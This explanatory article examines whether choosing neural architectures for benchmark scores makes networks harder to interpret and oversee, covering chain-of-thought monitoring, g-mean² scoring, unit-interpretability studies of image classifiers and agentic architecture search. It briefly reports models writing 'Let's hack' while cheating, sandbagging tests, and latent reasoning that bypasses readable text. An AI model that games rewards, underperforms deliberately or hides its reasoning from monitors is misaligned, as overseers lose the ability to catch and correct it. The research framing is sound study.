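# Does choosing neural network architectures for benchmark performance make them harder to interpret and oversee?

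## How architectures are chosen, and how networks are interpreted and overseen

A neural network is a program that turns an input, such as an image or a passage of text, into an output by passing numbers through many layers of simple calculations. Its architecture is the fixed plan that specifies how many layers there are, what each one computes, and which layers feed which. People choose the architecture or set up an automated search to choose it. Training then sets the weights, the millions or billions of adjustable numbers that determine what the network does. Both people and automated searches choose architectures mainly for their scores on standard tests (benchmarks) and their running costs, neither of which depends on how well a person can understand the network. The question is whether choosing architectures this way makes networks harder to interpret from the inside and harder to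 oversee while they work.

For example, a developer can raise a language model's scores by making the network deeper and wider. The model can then do more of the work behind each word internally, so less of it needs to appear in the reasoning it writes out before answering. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) compared models of different sizes and found that a smaller model, given more room to reason in writing, could come close to a larger one in ability and was easier to monitor, but used more computation per answer. A developer who looked only at scores and running costs would choose the larger model, probably without noticing that it was harder to monitor. Developers increasingly let such systems write code and operate computers with little supervision, so this makes misbehaviour harder to catch.

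### Layers, activations and the transformer

A layer takes a list of numbers, computes weighted sums of them and applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, often one that replaces negative values with zero. A neuron is the unit that produces one of these results, and its activation is the value it produces for a given input.

Nearly all leading language models use an architecture called the transformer. It handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps, at each token's position, a running list of numbers known as the residual stream. Every layer reads this stream and adds to it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability research, write one layer as two additions, here slightly simplified:

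h′ = h + Attention(h), then h″ = h′ + MLP(h′)

Here h is the stream as it enters the layer. Attention moves information between positions by comparing the current token with earlier ones and copying information from those that match. It does this with several "heads" in parallel, each with its own pattern of matching. The MLP (multilayer perceptron) transforms the information at each position separately, often retrieving stored facts. Since every component only adds to the stream, the stream's final state is the input plus all the contributions, and researchers can examine what each component contributed. Barez and colleagues give this as one reason the transformer suits close analysis. Developers adopted the transformer for its performance, so performance and ease of analysis do not always conflict.

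### Choosing by hand and by search

Developers choose the architectures of most large language models by hand, under competitive pressure. A team starts from a design that works and tests changes to it in modest-scale experiments called ablations. Hugging Face's *SmolLM3*, a report on a small open model, describes a typical case. The team replaced standard attention with a variant called grouped-query attention because, in a 3-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, the variant performed about as well and used considerably less memory during text generation. Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) warns that published reports "only show what worked". Outsiders therefore seldom learn which designs a team rejected, let alone whether any of them would have been easier to understand.

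Architectures chosen by hand have changed gradually. Raschka's *The Big LLM Architecture Comparison* finds that open models up to 2026 still resemble GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, in overall structure, with more efficient parts replacing older ones. As long as that remains true, tools that researchers built for one transformer should mostly work on the next.

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the choice of architecture. *Neural Architecture Search* (White, Safari and colleagues, 2023) divides it into three parts, following a 2018 survey with the same main title. The search space is the set of architectures the procedure may select. The search strategy decides which candidates to try, for instance by evolution, which makes slightly altered copies of good candidates. Performance estimation predicts a candidate's performance without fully training it. Some search spaces contain a few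 thousand architectures, and others contain vastly more. The NASNet space contains about 10³⁵. In that space, the search designs two small "cells", and a fixed outer plan determines how copies of them are stacked.

In its basic form the whole procedure solves one problem:

choose the architecture a that minimises L_val(w\*(a), a), where w\*(a) are the weights that minimise the training loss for a

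L_val is the error on held-out validation data. Variants of the formula add limits on size or running time. The basic formula ranks a network that nobody can understand above a transparent one if its error is lower by any amount. Human understanding enters only through the search space, and only by accident, because a space built from familiar human designs yields familiar-looking results. White and colleagues note that such a space also reduces the chance of finding anything truly new.

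Recent systems weaken even this connection. In *Agentic Neural Architecture Search*, Jeong, Kim and Kim (2026) let a language model design a starting network and divide it into as many as 20 slots, each with up to eight interchangeable modules. An evolutionary search then recombines the modules. The system selects networks on validation scores alone, and it beat published baselines on 11 of 17 tasks. Jeong and colleagues observe that networks found by search often contain components a human designer would not add, and they provide extra slots between modules so that the search can add them. On a task of classifying images projected onto a sphere, the search replaced the modules in two later stages and added more normalisation and activation steps to the early ones, and test error fell from 45.1% to 38.7%. The experiment did not measure whether such additions make a network harder to interpret.

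### Interpreting the internals

Anyone who holds a network's weights can inspect every number in it, but making sense of those numbers is difficult. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to explain a network's behaviour through the internal parts and steps that produce it. In *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, Sharkey, Batson and colleagues (2025) compare it to reverse engineering, in which researchers break the network into parts, form a hypothesis about what each part does, and then test it. The first step is already difficult. The obvious parts are neurons, attention heads and layers, but single neurons and heads often respond to several unrelated things, and some representations seem to spread across layers.

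Researchers therefore look for features, which are patterns of activations that correspond to recognisable concepts and change the model's behaviour when strengthened or suppressed. The leading explanation for neurons with many meanings is superposition, in which a layer stores more features than it has neurons. A layer with two neurons can give two features a neuron each. It can also hold three features if their directions lie 120 degrees apart, but then a feature active at strength 1 produces a false reading of −0.5 along each of the other two directions. In a space with thousands of dimensions, vastly more directions fit at nearly right angles to one another, and the false readings become small. Superposition lets the network store more features, but an observer can no longer match each neuron to a single meaning. Barez and colleagues caution that superposition remains a hypothesis for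 large language models, since neurons with mixed meanings can also arise when there are enough neurons for every feature.

Researchers use several tools to find features. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read one piece of information from a layer's activations, such as whether a word is a noun. A successful probe shows that the information is present, but doesn't show that the network uses it. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few entries from a very large learned dictionary. Researchers don't have to decide in advance what information to look for, and the entries are often easier to name than neurons, though many may play no causal part in what the model does. A circuit is a small portion of the network whose parts work together to carry out an identifiable task. In a well-known example, two attention heads find an earlier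 occurrence of the current word and copy whatever followed it.

"Less interpretable" can mean that fewer neurons have a single meaning, that probes recover less information, or that the circuit for a given task is larger. These measures can give different results, so a study that reports only one of them doesn't establish the others.

### Overseeing written reasoning

A model's chain of thought (CoT) is the text it writes while working towards an answer. A monitor, usually another language model, can read this text and flag signs of misbehaviour without access to the model's weights or activations. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, attribute the value of this method to the transformer architecture. While a transformer computes one token, information passes only from lower layers to higher ones, so the number of layers limits how many steps it can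 perform in sequence. A result from a high layer can return to the bottom of the network only as a written token. Any sufficiently long chain of reasoning must therefore pass through the text.

Korbak and colleagues call this the necessity to think out loud, and distinguish it from a propensity to do so on tasks the model could manage silently. Models that cheat have written things like "Let's hack" in their reasoning, but nobody knows how much of this disclosure comes from necessity. Necessity ensures only that some of the working appears in the text, not that people can read it or that the incriminating part was long enough to need writing down. It also applies only to architectures in which long reasoning has to pass through text. Latent reasoning, in which a model carries several steps of reasoning in activation vectors instead of words, removes that requirement. Opaque serial depth,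 the longest chain of computation that bypasses any readable state, is one way to measure how much unwritten reasoning an architecture allows.

*Monitoring Monitorability*, an OpenAI study by Guan, Wang and colleagues, defines monitorability as how accurately a monitor can predict a stated property of a model's behaviour, such as whether it is cheating. Monitorability therefore depends on both the model and the monitor. For example, a monitor that cannot read French cannot monitor reasoning written in French, even if that reasoning is perfectly honest. The text does not have to record every step, either. *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations* (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a model that omits 2 × 2 = 4 from a long multiplication. A monitor that knows this fact can still follow the work.

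*Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) separates three ways for monitoring to fail: the text lacks the relevant information, the text contains it but is hard to understand, or the text is clear and the monitor still gets it wrong. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) offers proxies for the first two, coverage and legibility, that take little compute. If coverage is poor, a better monitor cannot recover the missing information. Changing the architecture most directly affects coverage, because the architecture determines how much a model can do before it has to write anything.

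### The g-mean² score

Guan and colleagues score monitorability with g-mean², the true positive rate multiplied by the true negative rate. The true positive rate is how often the monitor flags a case that has the property it is meant to detect, and the true negative rate is how often it doesn't flag a case that lacks the property. Suppose one monitor checks 1,000 runs from each of two models. Model A cheats in 100 runs and model B in 10, and the monitor is equally good at reading both.

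| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Cheating runs flagged | 80 of 100 | 8 of 10 |
| Honest runs flagged by mistake | 90 of 900 | 99 of 990 |
| Accuracy | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| F1 (a common score that combines precision and recall) | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| g-mean² | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 | 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 |

F1 drops sharply for model B only because B cheats less often. Accuracy has a different problem. A monitor that never flags anything would have an accuracy of 0.90 on model A, higher than the real monitor's, but a g-mean² of 0. A monitor that flips a coin would have a g-mean² of 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, so chance level is 0.25, not 0.

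Some tests lack clear labels. When researchers add a hint to a multiple-choice question, a model that picks the hinted answer might have picked it without the hint. Guan and colleagues therefore run each question with and without the hint. If the model picks the hinted option 25% of the time without the hint and 85% of the time with it, the hint accounts for at least 60 of those 85 points, or about 71%. A monitor then gets a true positive rate of 1 if it detects the hint's influence in at least 71% of the runs that end in the hinted answer. Mathematics problems with a known list of valid solution methods have no clear negatives, so the true negative rate is set to 1 by convention. Scores from different kinds of test are therefore not directly comparable.

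Noise can also look like a real decline. In OpenAI's early results, monitorability on a test of sandbagging (deliberate underperformance) dropped late in one training run. Guan and colleagues later traced the drop to questions on which the intervention no longer had a real effect. Their corrected method uses some of the samples to choose the questions and the rest to compute the score. It flags those late results as too unreliable to report.

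### Two hypotheses about performance and opacity

The statistician Leo Breiman took the pessimistic view in 2001: "Accuracy generally requires more complex prediction methods." Rudin (2025) quotes and disputes this claim in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*. For neural networks, the corresponding hypothesis is that pressure for performance favours dense, entangled computation. Barez and colleagues offer a mechanism by attributing superposition to "architectural permissiveness". If the design doesn't prevent features from sharing neurons, training can pack in more of them, and a network that stores more features tends to predict better. A similar pressure may act on written reasoning, since each token takes time and money to generate, and a design that does the same work without writing it out appears to save both.

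Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, has long argued against a necessary trade-off between accuracy and interpretability, which Rudin (2018) calls a myth in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*. A much-copied chart from the US defence research agency DARPA, which shows accuracy falling as interpretability rises, was not based on data, and Rudin doubts that it is fair to compare a decision-tree algorithm from 1984 with deep learning from 2018. In Rudin's own work on predicting failures in New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, while being able to read the models and correct the data led to significant gains. COMPAS, a proprietary tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, uses more than 130 factors and is about as accurate as three if-then rules based on age and past offences.

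The general argument behind these cases concerns what Breiman named the Rashomon effect, in which many different models fit the same data about equally well. Rudin reasons that if the set of good models is large, it probably contains some that a simpler function can approximate closely, and that simpler function is then a good model too. Noise makes the set large. When outcomes are partly random, complicated models generalise poorly, so analysts have to restrict themselves to simpler ones, and a larger share of the remaining models performs about the same.

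Rudin concedes that the argument is weaker where noise is low. A picture of a chair, for example, always shows a chair, and very complex networks dominate in vision and language. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (Rudin, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) likewise applies the argument mainly to noisy tabular data. Rudin has separate evidence for images. Networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of it with learned prototypes, such as a typical head or wing, were about as accurate as the ordinary networks they were derived from. But the prototypes explain only the final decision, and the layers that compute the comparison are still an ordinary deep network.

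The two hypotheses conflict less than they appear to. Interpretable models may exist among the best performers but never be found, because a search that ranks models by error alone does not favour them, and Rudin grants that they may be hard to find. Rudin proposes adding a preference for interpretability to the objective. For decision rules, the procedure minimises the error rate plus λ times the size of the model; with λ = 0.01, it accepts a loss of up to one percentage point of training accuracy for each rule it removes. For neural networks, the main practical questions are whether anyone can define a comparable penalty for opacity and how much it would reduce performance.

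### What a fair comparison holds fixed

Newer architectures usually come with larger models, more data and different training, each of which can affect what an observer sees. Training alone can have a large effect. When Guan and colleagues rewarded a model about the size of OpenAI's o4-mini for reasoning that made its later actions hard to predict, its monitorability fell sharply, although its architecture had not changed. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports that training a model explicitly to be monitorable increased its monitorability.

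A more capable model can solve a given problem with less written reasoning, so a monitor may learn less from that reasoning even if the architecture hides nothing new. To control for this, OpenAI trained a family of models across a hundredfold range of pretraining compute, gave them all the same further training on mathematics, science and coding, and compared their monitorability at equal average pass rates on three capability tests. The company calls the downside of choosing the more readable option a "monitorability tax". The comparison is limited because OpenAI trained each model only once, and the medium-sized one fell well off the trend.

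Experimenters often can't hold capability, size and data fixed together, because a better architecture gets more capability out of the same size and data. They can give the weaker architecture extra training or let it write longer reasoning until it catches up, or they can keep the training identical and report the difference in capability alongside the difference in monitorability. Comparisons between successive commercial models seldom allow either, so when a release such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessors, the drop alone is not enough to tell whether architecture, size or training caused it.

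## Image classifiers: whether better scores came with less interpretable units

Image classification has the longest record of researchers choosing architectures by a single benchmark. The benchmark, ImageNet, tests how well a network sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, with a training set of about 1.2 million images. Through the 2010s, a new design usually won attention by making fewer errors on this test. AlexNet (2012) was followed by VGG and GoogLeNet (2014) and then ResNet (2015). ResNet added connections that carry a layer's input past the layer, which let researchers train much deeper networks. Later designs include ConvNeXt and the vision transformer (ViT), which applies the transformer architecture to patches of an image.

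All of these except the ViT are convolutional networks. A convolutional layer slides small learned filters across the image, and each filter produces a grid of activations that shows where its pattern occurs. Researchers treat each filter as one unit, comparable to a neuron. Two large studies compared how well people can understand these units in older and newer networks, with seemingly opposite results.

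### Counting the units that match a concept

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, found a way to label units automatically. They merged several image collections into one, called Broden, which has labels for objects, parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours, most of them marked pixel by pixel. For each unit, the method finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the images. It then enlarges the unit's activation grid to the size of the image, keeps the regions above that level, and compares them with the labelled pixels for each concept:

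IoU (intersection over union) = pixels in both regions ÷ pixels in either region, each summed over the whole dataset

A unit counts as a detector for its best-matching concept if the IoU is above 0.04, which is a lenient standard. Suppose Broden has 10,000 lamp pixels, a unit's strongest responses cover 5,000 pixels, and 1,000 pixels are in both. The IoU is 1,000 ÷ 14,000, or about 0.07, so the unit counts as a lamp detector even though four fifths of its strongest responses fall outside lamps. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

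A layer's score is the number of different concepts it has detectors for. In the last convolutional layer, ResNet scored highest, followed by VGG, GoogLeNet and AlexNet. ResNet was also the most accurate of the four on ImageNet, and AlexNet the least. Bau and colleagues suggested that deeper architectures allow greater interpretability, although VGG, with 16 layers, scored higher than GoogLeNet, with 22.

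The ranking depends on whether one counts concepts per layer or per unit. An extended version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), added DenseNet, which came second to ResNet in the number of concepts. But when the researchers divided that number by the number of units in the layer, VGG came first. ResNet's last layer has 2,048 units and VGG's has 512, so ResNet has many more chances to match a concept. The researchers preferred the undivided count because it better reflects the range of concepts a network represents.

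Their experiments on AlexNet alone give better evidence about cause, because fewer things vary at once. In one, they applied a random rotation to the 256 units of the last convolutional layer, so that each new unit was a mixture of all the old ones. The layer still held the same information, but the number of concepts with a detector fell by 80%. When they retrained the layers above, accuracy reached 51.7% with the rotation and 51.9% without it. A network can lose most of its interpretable units with almost no drop in accuracy, so a benchmark score would not reveal the change.

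In another experiment, Bau and colleagues added batch normalisation, a popular component that rescales each unit's activations and speeds up training. Accuracy rose from 50.0% to 50.5%, but the number of detectors fell significantly. The researchers suspect that the rescaling makes it easy for training to rotate the representation, much as they had done by hand. This is the clearest evidence in either study that a change developers adopt for performance can make units less interpretable. Batch normalisation didn't decide the ranking, though, since ResNet uses it and still came first.

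Researchers tripled the width of AlexNet's last convolutional layer to 768 units and simplified the layers after it. The modified network was half a percentage point less accurate, but its units detected many more concepts. Widening the layer further, to 1,024 or 2,048 units, added few new concepts.

### Asking people to predict a unit's response

Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, used human participants instead of a list of concepts. For a given unit, a participant saw nine images that activate it very strongly and nine from the opposite extreme. The participant then saw two new images, one from each extreme, and had to pick the one that activates the unit strongly. Someone who understands the unit should usually be right, compared with half the time for someone guessing. The example images were photographs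 in one version of the task and synthetic images in another, where an algorithm had adjusted them to push the unit's activation as far as possible.

The experiment covered nine networks. Six had different architectures: GoogLeNet, ResNet-50, a wider ResNet-50, DenseNet-201, ConvNeXt-B and ViT-B. The other three used the ResNet-50 or ViT-B architecture but were trained differently. Two were trained on 400 million captioned images, and one was trained to resist small, deliberately misleading changes to its input. The networks ranged from 6.8 million weights (GoogLeNet) to 89 million (ConvNeXt-B). The researchers drew 84 units at random from the layers of each network and had 30 people judge each unit. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 responses, of which 76,000 passed the quality checks.

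When the examples were photographs, participants answered correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet, then almost a decade old, and both ConvNeXt and ViT scored below it. Most differences between networks were not statistically significant. When planning the study, the researchers had set ten percentage points as the smallest difference that would matter in practice. The nine networks' ImageNet accuracy ranged from about 60% to 85% and had no visible relation to the photograph scores. With synthetic images, participants' scores fell as ImageNet accuracy rose, but the researchers left out the ViTs because they had no sound way to make the images for them.

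These results show that large gains in accuracy brought no gain in interpretability, and perhaps a small loss. The paper's abstract overstates this when it describes modern models as "sacrificing interpretability for accuracy".

Even the 80% figure overstates how interpretable the units are, because the two test images came from the extremes of the unit's range. When Zimmermann and colleagues used slightly less extreme images, at the 99th percentile of activation, performance dropped sharply on the two networks they retested. With synthetic examples, it fell almost to chance. People could recognise what a unit responds to most strongly without being able to predict its ordinary behaviour.

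### Why the two studies disagree

ResNet led the 2017 Network Dissection ranking and GoogLeNet came third of four, yet in 2023 people understood GoogLeNet's units at least as well as ResNet's. Both results can be true because Network Dissection counts the different concepts a network's units detect, while the human test averages over units, so uninterpretable units lower only the human test score. For example, suppose one network has 2,000 units in its last layer, 300 of which detect different concepts, and another has 500 units, 150 of which do. The first has the higher count, but only 15% of its units are detectors, compared with 30% in the second.

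The measures also count different units as interpretable. A unit that responds reliably to a pattern missing from Broden does not count as interpretable in Network Dissection, but participants in Zimmermann and colleagues' study can learn the pattern from the examples without having a word for it. A unit can also pass Network Dissection's 0.04 threshold for "lamp" and still respond to many other things. Network Dissection's ranking covers only the last convolutional layer, where object detectors are most common, while Zimmermann and colleagues sampled units throughout each network.

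Neither comparison isolates the effect of architecture. Bau and colleagues trained their networks on the same sets of images, but depth, width and batch normalisation all varied together. The 2023 networks also differed in their training procedures. Neither study matched networks for accuracy or included a network found by automated search. Both also rest on the assumption that single units are the right thing to examine. The rotation experiment shows that a network with unreadable units may still hold the same concepts in other directions, where someone with a suitable tool could find them.

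### An automated test on 835 networks

Nine networks are too few to establish a trend. In 2024, *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel) replaced the participants with a program that compares each test image with the examples, using a measure of visual similarity fitted to human judgements. The program's average scores for networks correlated at 0.98 with the human ones. For single units the correlation was 0.80, close to the maximum of 0.82 that noise in the human data allows. The program also predicted which untested units people would find easiest and hardest, and a new experiment with 236 participants confirmed the predictions.

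The researchers then scored the interpretability of more than 70 million units in 835 networks. GoogLeNet scored highest. More accurate networks tended to score lower, with a correlation of roughly −0.5, so accuracy accounts for about a quarter of the variation in scores between networks. Average scores ranged only from about 0.80 to 0.91, and most of the difference came from the worst units. The best units were about equally clear in every network, but some networks had a large group of units that were close to unreadable. Wider layers scored higher, as superposition would predict, since fewer features have to share a unit when a layer has more units. This also fits the AlexNet result.

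This is the strongest evidence that choosing by ImageNet score has favoured less interpretable units. But it is a correlation, the 835 networks differ in training as well as design, and many of them are closely related. Training alone can produce the same pattern. In a single ResNet-50, the interpretability score rose sharply during the first pass through the training data, then fell as accuracy improved. The researchers suggest that the network first learns simple detectors for colours and basic shapes, then replaces them with more complex ones that are harder to recognise.

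### Comparisons from 2025 and 2026

*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) raises doubts about the human test itself. It repeated the test for two of the networks but replaced the strongly activating examples with images from the middle of the unit's range, which tell a participant almost nothing about the unit. Participants should have dropped to chance level, 50%. They scored 60.0% on ResNet-50 and 53.6% on ViT-B/32, apparently by using the weakly activating examples to work out what the unit does not respond to. In 2023, participants had scored 83% on ResNet-50 and 80% on ViT-B/32. Those scores are 23 and 27 points above the new baselines, which puts ViT-B/32 ahead.

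Colin and colleagues corrected only two networks, so nobody knows whether GoogLeNet would keep its lead. The problem probably affects the automated score too, because the program also compares test images with the weakly activating examples and its designers calibrated it on the uncorrected human data. Other evidence still counts against the ViT. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) reports a human test of synthetic images in which participants found a ViT harder to interpret than either ResNet-50 or VGG-16.

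Network Dissection also has problems with newer designs. *Faithful and Stable Neuron Explanations for Trustworthy Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) reports that Network Dissection's results vary a lot between ResNet-50, ViT-B/16 and ConvNeXt-Base, with the most diverse concepts in ConvNeXt. This again disagrees with the tests on human participants, in which ConvNeXt was among the networks that did worse than GoogLeNet.

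Researchers can also train a sparse autoencoder on a layer and test the features it finds instead of single units. Evidence on how much this helps is mixed. In *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025), people judged these features more interpretable than raw neurons in every layer, without knowing which were which. An exploratory check in the 835-network study, using the automated score, found no systematic difference.

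Colin and colleagues used sparse autoencoder features to compare six vision transformers. Participants saw examples of a feature and either clicked where they expected it to appear in a new image or described it in words. The analysis covered 13,400 responses from 377 people. On the clicking task, where 50 is chance, a ViT-B trained on labelled images scored 86. Four more general-purpose models of about the same size, trained on captions or unlabelled images, scored between 71 and 80. These five networks have nearly the same architecture, so the gap of up to 15 points must come mostly from training.

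Colin and colleagues found no significant correlation between the six models' interpretability and their performance on any of three tasks, and conclude that the two are unrelated. Six models are too few to support that conclusion. The correlations with ImageNet accuracy ranged from −0.48 to −0.60, about as negative as in the 835-network study, but correlations of this size can't be statistically significant in such a small sample. Interpretability scores did rise with how tightly a feature's activations were concentrated in one part of the image. The general-purpose model DINOv3, whose training encourages this concentration, scored about nine points higher than its predecessor, DINOv2.

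Shen, Qi and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Pre-trained Representation Classifiability can Boost its Interpretability*, reached the opposite conclusion from the 835-network study. They describe each image by how strongly its representation matches each concept in a library, such as "a sandpiper", and keep only the strongest matches. They then train a simple classifier on those matches and divide its accuracy by that of the original representation. Their interpretability score is the average of this ratio over many choices of how many matches to keep. Across ResNets, ViTs, ConvNeXts and a related family, Swin, more accurate networks generally scored higher, most consistently among networks of the same architecture but different sizes. With one choice of concepts, ViT-B kept 97.4% of its accuracy and the larger ViT-L 98.7%.

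This score measures how much useful information remains after translation into named concepts, so a network can do well on it without any person understanding anything. The score also doesn't depend on which units carry the information. Rotating a layer, as Bau and colleagues did, would leave it unchanged, because the directions that stand for concepts would rotate too. One measure can rise while the other falls, even within one architecture. As a ResNet-50 trained, its units became harder to recognise on the automated test, while Shen and colleagues found that their score for a ResNet-50 rose in the later stages of training. Whether a more accurate classifier is harder to interpret therefore depends partly on whether the observer has to read its units one by one or can learn new directions to read instead.

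## Automated architecture search with performance as its only goal

People who design a network by hand can usually say why they included each part. A search keeps a part because candidates that contain it scored higher, along with any other property that tends to accompany a high score. A search can therefore give a network properties that nobody chose or measured. Researchers have documented two such side effects in image classifiers. A search could reduce interpretability in the same way, though neither documented effect is a loss of interpretability.

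### What early searches selected by accident

In the late 2010s, most search methods built networks from repeated cells, as in the NASNet space. *Understanding Architectures Learnt by Cell-based Neural Architecture Search* (Shu, Wang and Cai, 2019) compared the cells selected by five popular methods. Inside a cell, input nodes hold the outputs of the preceding cells, intermediate nodes transform them, and an output node collects the results. A cell's depth is the number of connections on the longest path from input to output. Its width is roughly the number of intermediate nodes that connect directly to the input nodes, though a node counts as half if one of its two connections comes from another intermediate node.

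In a cell with two inputs and four intermediate nodes, the greatest possible width is 4 and the smallest possible depth is 2. DARTS, a widely used method, selected a cell with a width of 3.5 and a depth of 3. The other cells also tended to be about as wide and shallow as their search spaces allowed.

The reason is that these methods save time by judging each candidate after very little training, so a network that learns quickly looks better than one that learns slowly but ends up more accurate. To test this explanation, Shu and colleagues rewired the DARTS cell at random and trained all the resulting versions, which were deeper and narrower. The deeper and narrower the cell, the more slowly it learned. When they raised the learning rate tenfold, one of the rewired versions failed to learn at all. Changing the operations but not the wiring made almost no difference to how fast the cell learned.

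Shu and colleagues also analysed a simplified cell with only linear operations. During training, each weight matrix moves in the direction of its gradient, and training goes smoothly if the gradient changes slowly as the weights change. For the i-th matrix in the narrowest possible cell, where each node feeds the next, the limit on how fast the gradient can change is larger than in the widest cell by a factor of

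λ₁ × λ₂ × … × λᵢ₋₁

where each λ is the largest eigenvalue of an earlier matrix (roughly, the most it can stretch its input). If every λ is 1.5, the factor for the fourth matrix is 1.5³, or about 3.4. The bound on the noise in the gradient grows even faster.

Quick learning did not guarantee a better final network. For four of the five methods, at least one randomly rewired version of the cell was more accurate after training than the original. When the researchers rewired the five cells to be as wide and shallow as possible, all five made fewer errors on one image dataset and more on another.

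The second side effect is vulnerability to attack. Pang, Xi and colleagues (2021), in *On the Security Risks of AutoML*, compared networks from ten search methods with seven hand-designed networks, including ResNet and VGG. The searched networks tended to be more vulnerable to a range of attacks. This weakness did not show in their accuracy, which was 96.7% to 97.2% on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, compared with 95.1% to 96.8% for the hand-designed networks. Pang and colleagues suggest that the properties that make a network quick to train also make it easier to attack. One of the ten methods picked cells at random from the same search space, and its networks were less consistently vulnerable, which suggests that the vulnerability came more from selection than from the search space. Making the cells deeper reduced the vulnerability somewhat, but it also lowered accuracy and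 lengthened the search.

So a search selects for any trait that correlates with its shortcut for judging networks, which in these cases was performance early in training. If entangled features helped a network learn quickly, the search would select for them too. Nobody has shown that they do, and the bias found here is towards shallower cells. A shallower network has, if anything, less room for long hidden computations, but its units aren't necessarily easier to interpret. Image networks with more units per layer have been found to have clearer units, but that finding may not apply here because width in these cells means the number of parallel branches.

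### ASI-Arch: language models as architects

The older methods could only recombine parts that people had listed in advance. Xu, Liu and colleagues removed that restriction in *Neural Architecture Discovery via Autonomous Evolution* (2025), first released in July 2025 as "AlphaGo Moment for Model Architecture Discovery". In their system, ASI-Arch, language models propose new architectures, write the code and run the experiments. The task was to improve linear attention, starting from a human design called DeltaNet. The computation needed for standard attention grows with the square of the text's length. Linear attention keeps a running summary of fixed size, so its computation grows only in proportion to the length.

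Each cycle begins with an agent called the Researcher, which receives one of the ten best designs so far, four others for variety, and relevant extracts from a library based on about 100 published papers. It writes new code and a motivation for the change. Checks then reject proposals that repeat earlier ones or contain serious errors. The Engineer trains and tests the network, with a debugging agent to repair failed runs. The Analyzer compares the result with closely related designs and sends the Researcher an explanation of why it did better or worse.

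The search ranks designs by a fitness score:

fitness = ⅓ × [σ(improvement in training loss) + σ(improvement in benchmark score) + judge's rating]

The function σ maps each improvement to a value between 0 and 1, so that no single measure can dominate. The judge is another language model, which rates a design's complexity, efficiency, elegance and novelty, also from 0 to 1. Suppose two designs both earn 0.7 for loss and 0.6 for benchmarks. If the judge gives one 0.8 and the other 0.5, their fitness scores are 0.7 and 0.6.

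So performance is not quite the only goal, and the judge's influence grows during the run because σ flattens out as the other two improvements get larger. Complexity and elegance are the parts of the score closest to interpretability, but they describe the design and its code, and a short, elegant program can still produce a trained network that nobody understands. Xu and colleagues don't include interpretability or oversight in the score or in the instructions they published for the agents. They ask the Researcher for "bold changes" and tell the code checker to ignore whether an approach is standard. Rewarding novelty may even make the networks harder to interpret, since interpretability researchers have built their tools for familiar designs.

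Xu and colleagues expected the search to exploit flaws in the score. The system discards any design whose training loss falls more than 10% below DeltaNet's, because a gain that large probably means the network has access to the tokens it is supposed to predict. Later tests confirm that changing a token doesn't affect the activations at earlier ones. The researchers could write these checks because they knew which shortcut they wanted to prevent, but the checks wouldn't reject a design just for being harder to interpret.

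ASI-Arch ran 1,773 experiments on networks with 20 million weights and found 1,350 designs that beat DeltaNet and passed the filters. The researchers tested about 150 of these designs at 340 million weights, and 105 beat the best existing designs. They then trained five at 1.3 billion weights. The best of the five averaged 52.01% accuracy, compared with 51.04% for DeltaNet and 51.38% for Mamba2, the strongest human design in the comparison. Four of the five beat Mamba2.

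The winning designs send information along several parallel paths and use small learned components, called routers and gates, to set how much each path contributes for each token. One of them, PathGateFusionNet, first sets how much of a token to copy directly, then divides the rest between a short-range path, a long-range path and DeltaNet's original mechanism. A language model traced where each idea came from and classed only 6.6% of the ideas in the 105 successful designs as original, compared with 10.4% in the others.

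It isn't clear whether such a network is harder to interpret than DeltaNet. It has more parts to explain, and a behaviour may depend on several paths at once. But a gate's value is a single number that researchers can record for every token, and it directly shows how much the network relied on a given path. Each design also comes with a written motivation and an analysis, which older search methods didn't provide. These documents explain why the design should score well, but they don't explain how the trained network reaches a particular answer.

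The finalists' speed and memory use show what can happen to a property that counts for little in the score. Efficiency affected the fitness score only as one of the judge's four criteria, though a rule also stopped runs more than twice as slow as the baseline. The five finalists read input text at 52% to 59% of DeltaNet's speed and needed 42% to 99% more memory. Xu and colleagues call this competitive, since several finalists are about as fast as Mamba2. The search still traded a good deal of efficiency for about one percentage point of accuracy, and interpretability had even less protection.

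An architecture search can also influence designs outside it. ASI-Arch summarised its successful designs as general rules about routing, gating and stability, then applied them to three other architectures. Average accuracy rose by 2.05 points in one case and by 0.35 and 0.14 in the others. If the original designs had a hidden drawback, rules like these could introduce it into other architectures.

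### Agent research in 2026

*ASI-Evolve* (2026) extends the approach beyond architectures to preparing training data and designing training algorithms. That could make it even harder to separate the effects of architecture from those of training.

In October 2026, *Building AI Research Teams for Autonomous Discovery of Linear Attention Architectures* described a team of 16 agents, all running on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. The team was limited to 80 research iterations. After each agent had taken one turn, the system used a rule to select the next agent, balancing past success against the value of trying agents with few turns. The team searched using models with about 150 million weights, and the researchers scaled the best design up to 1.3 billion.

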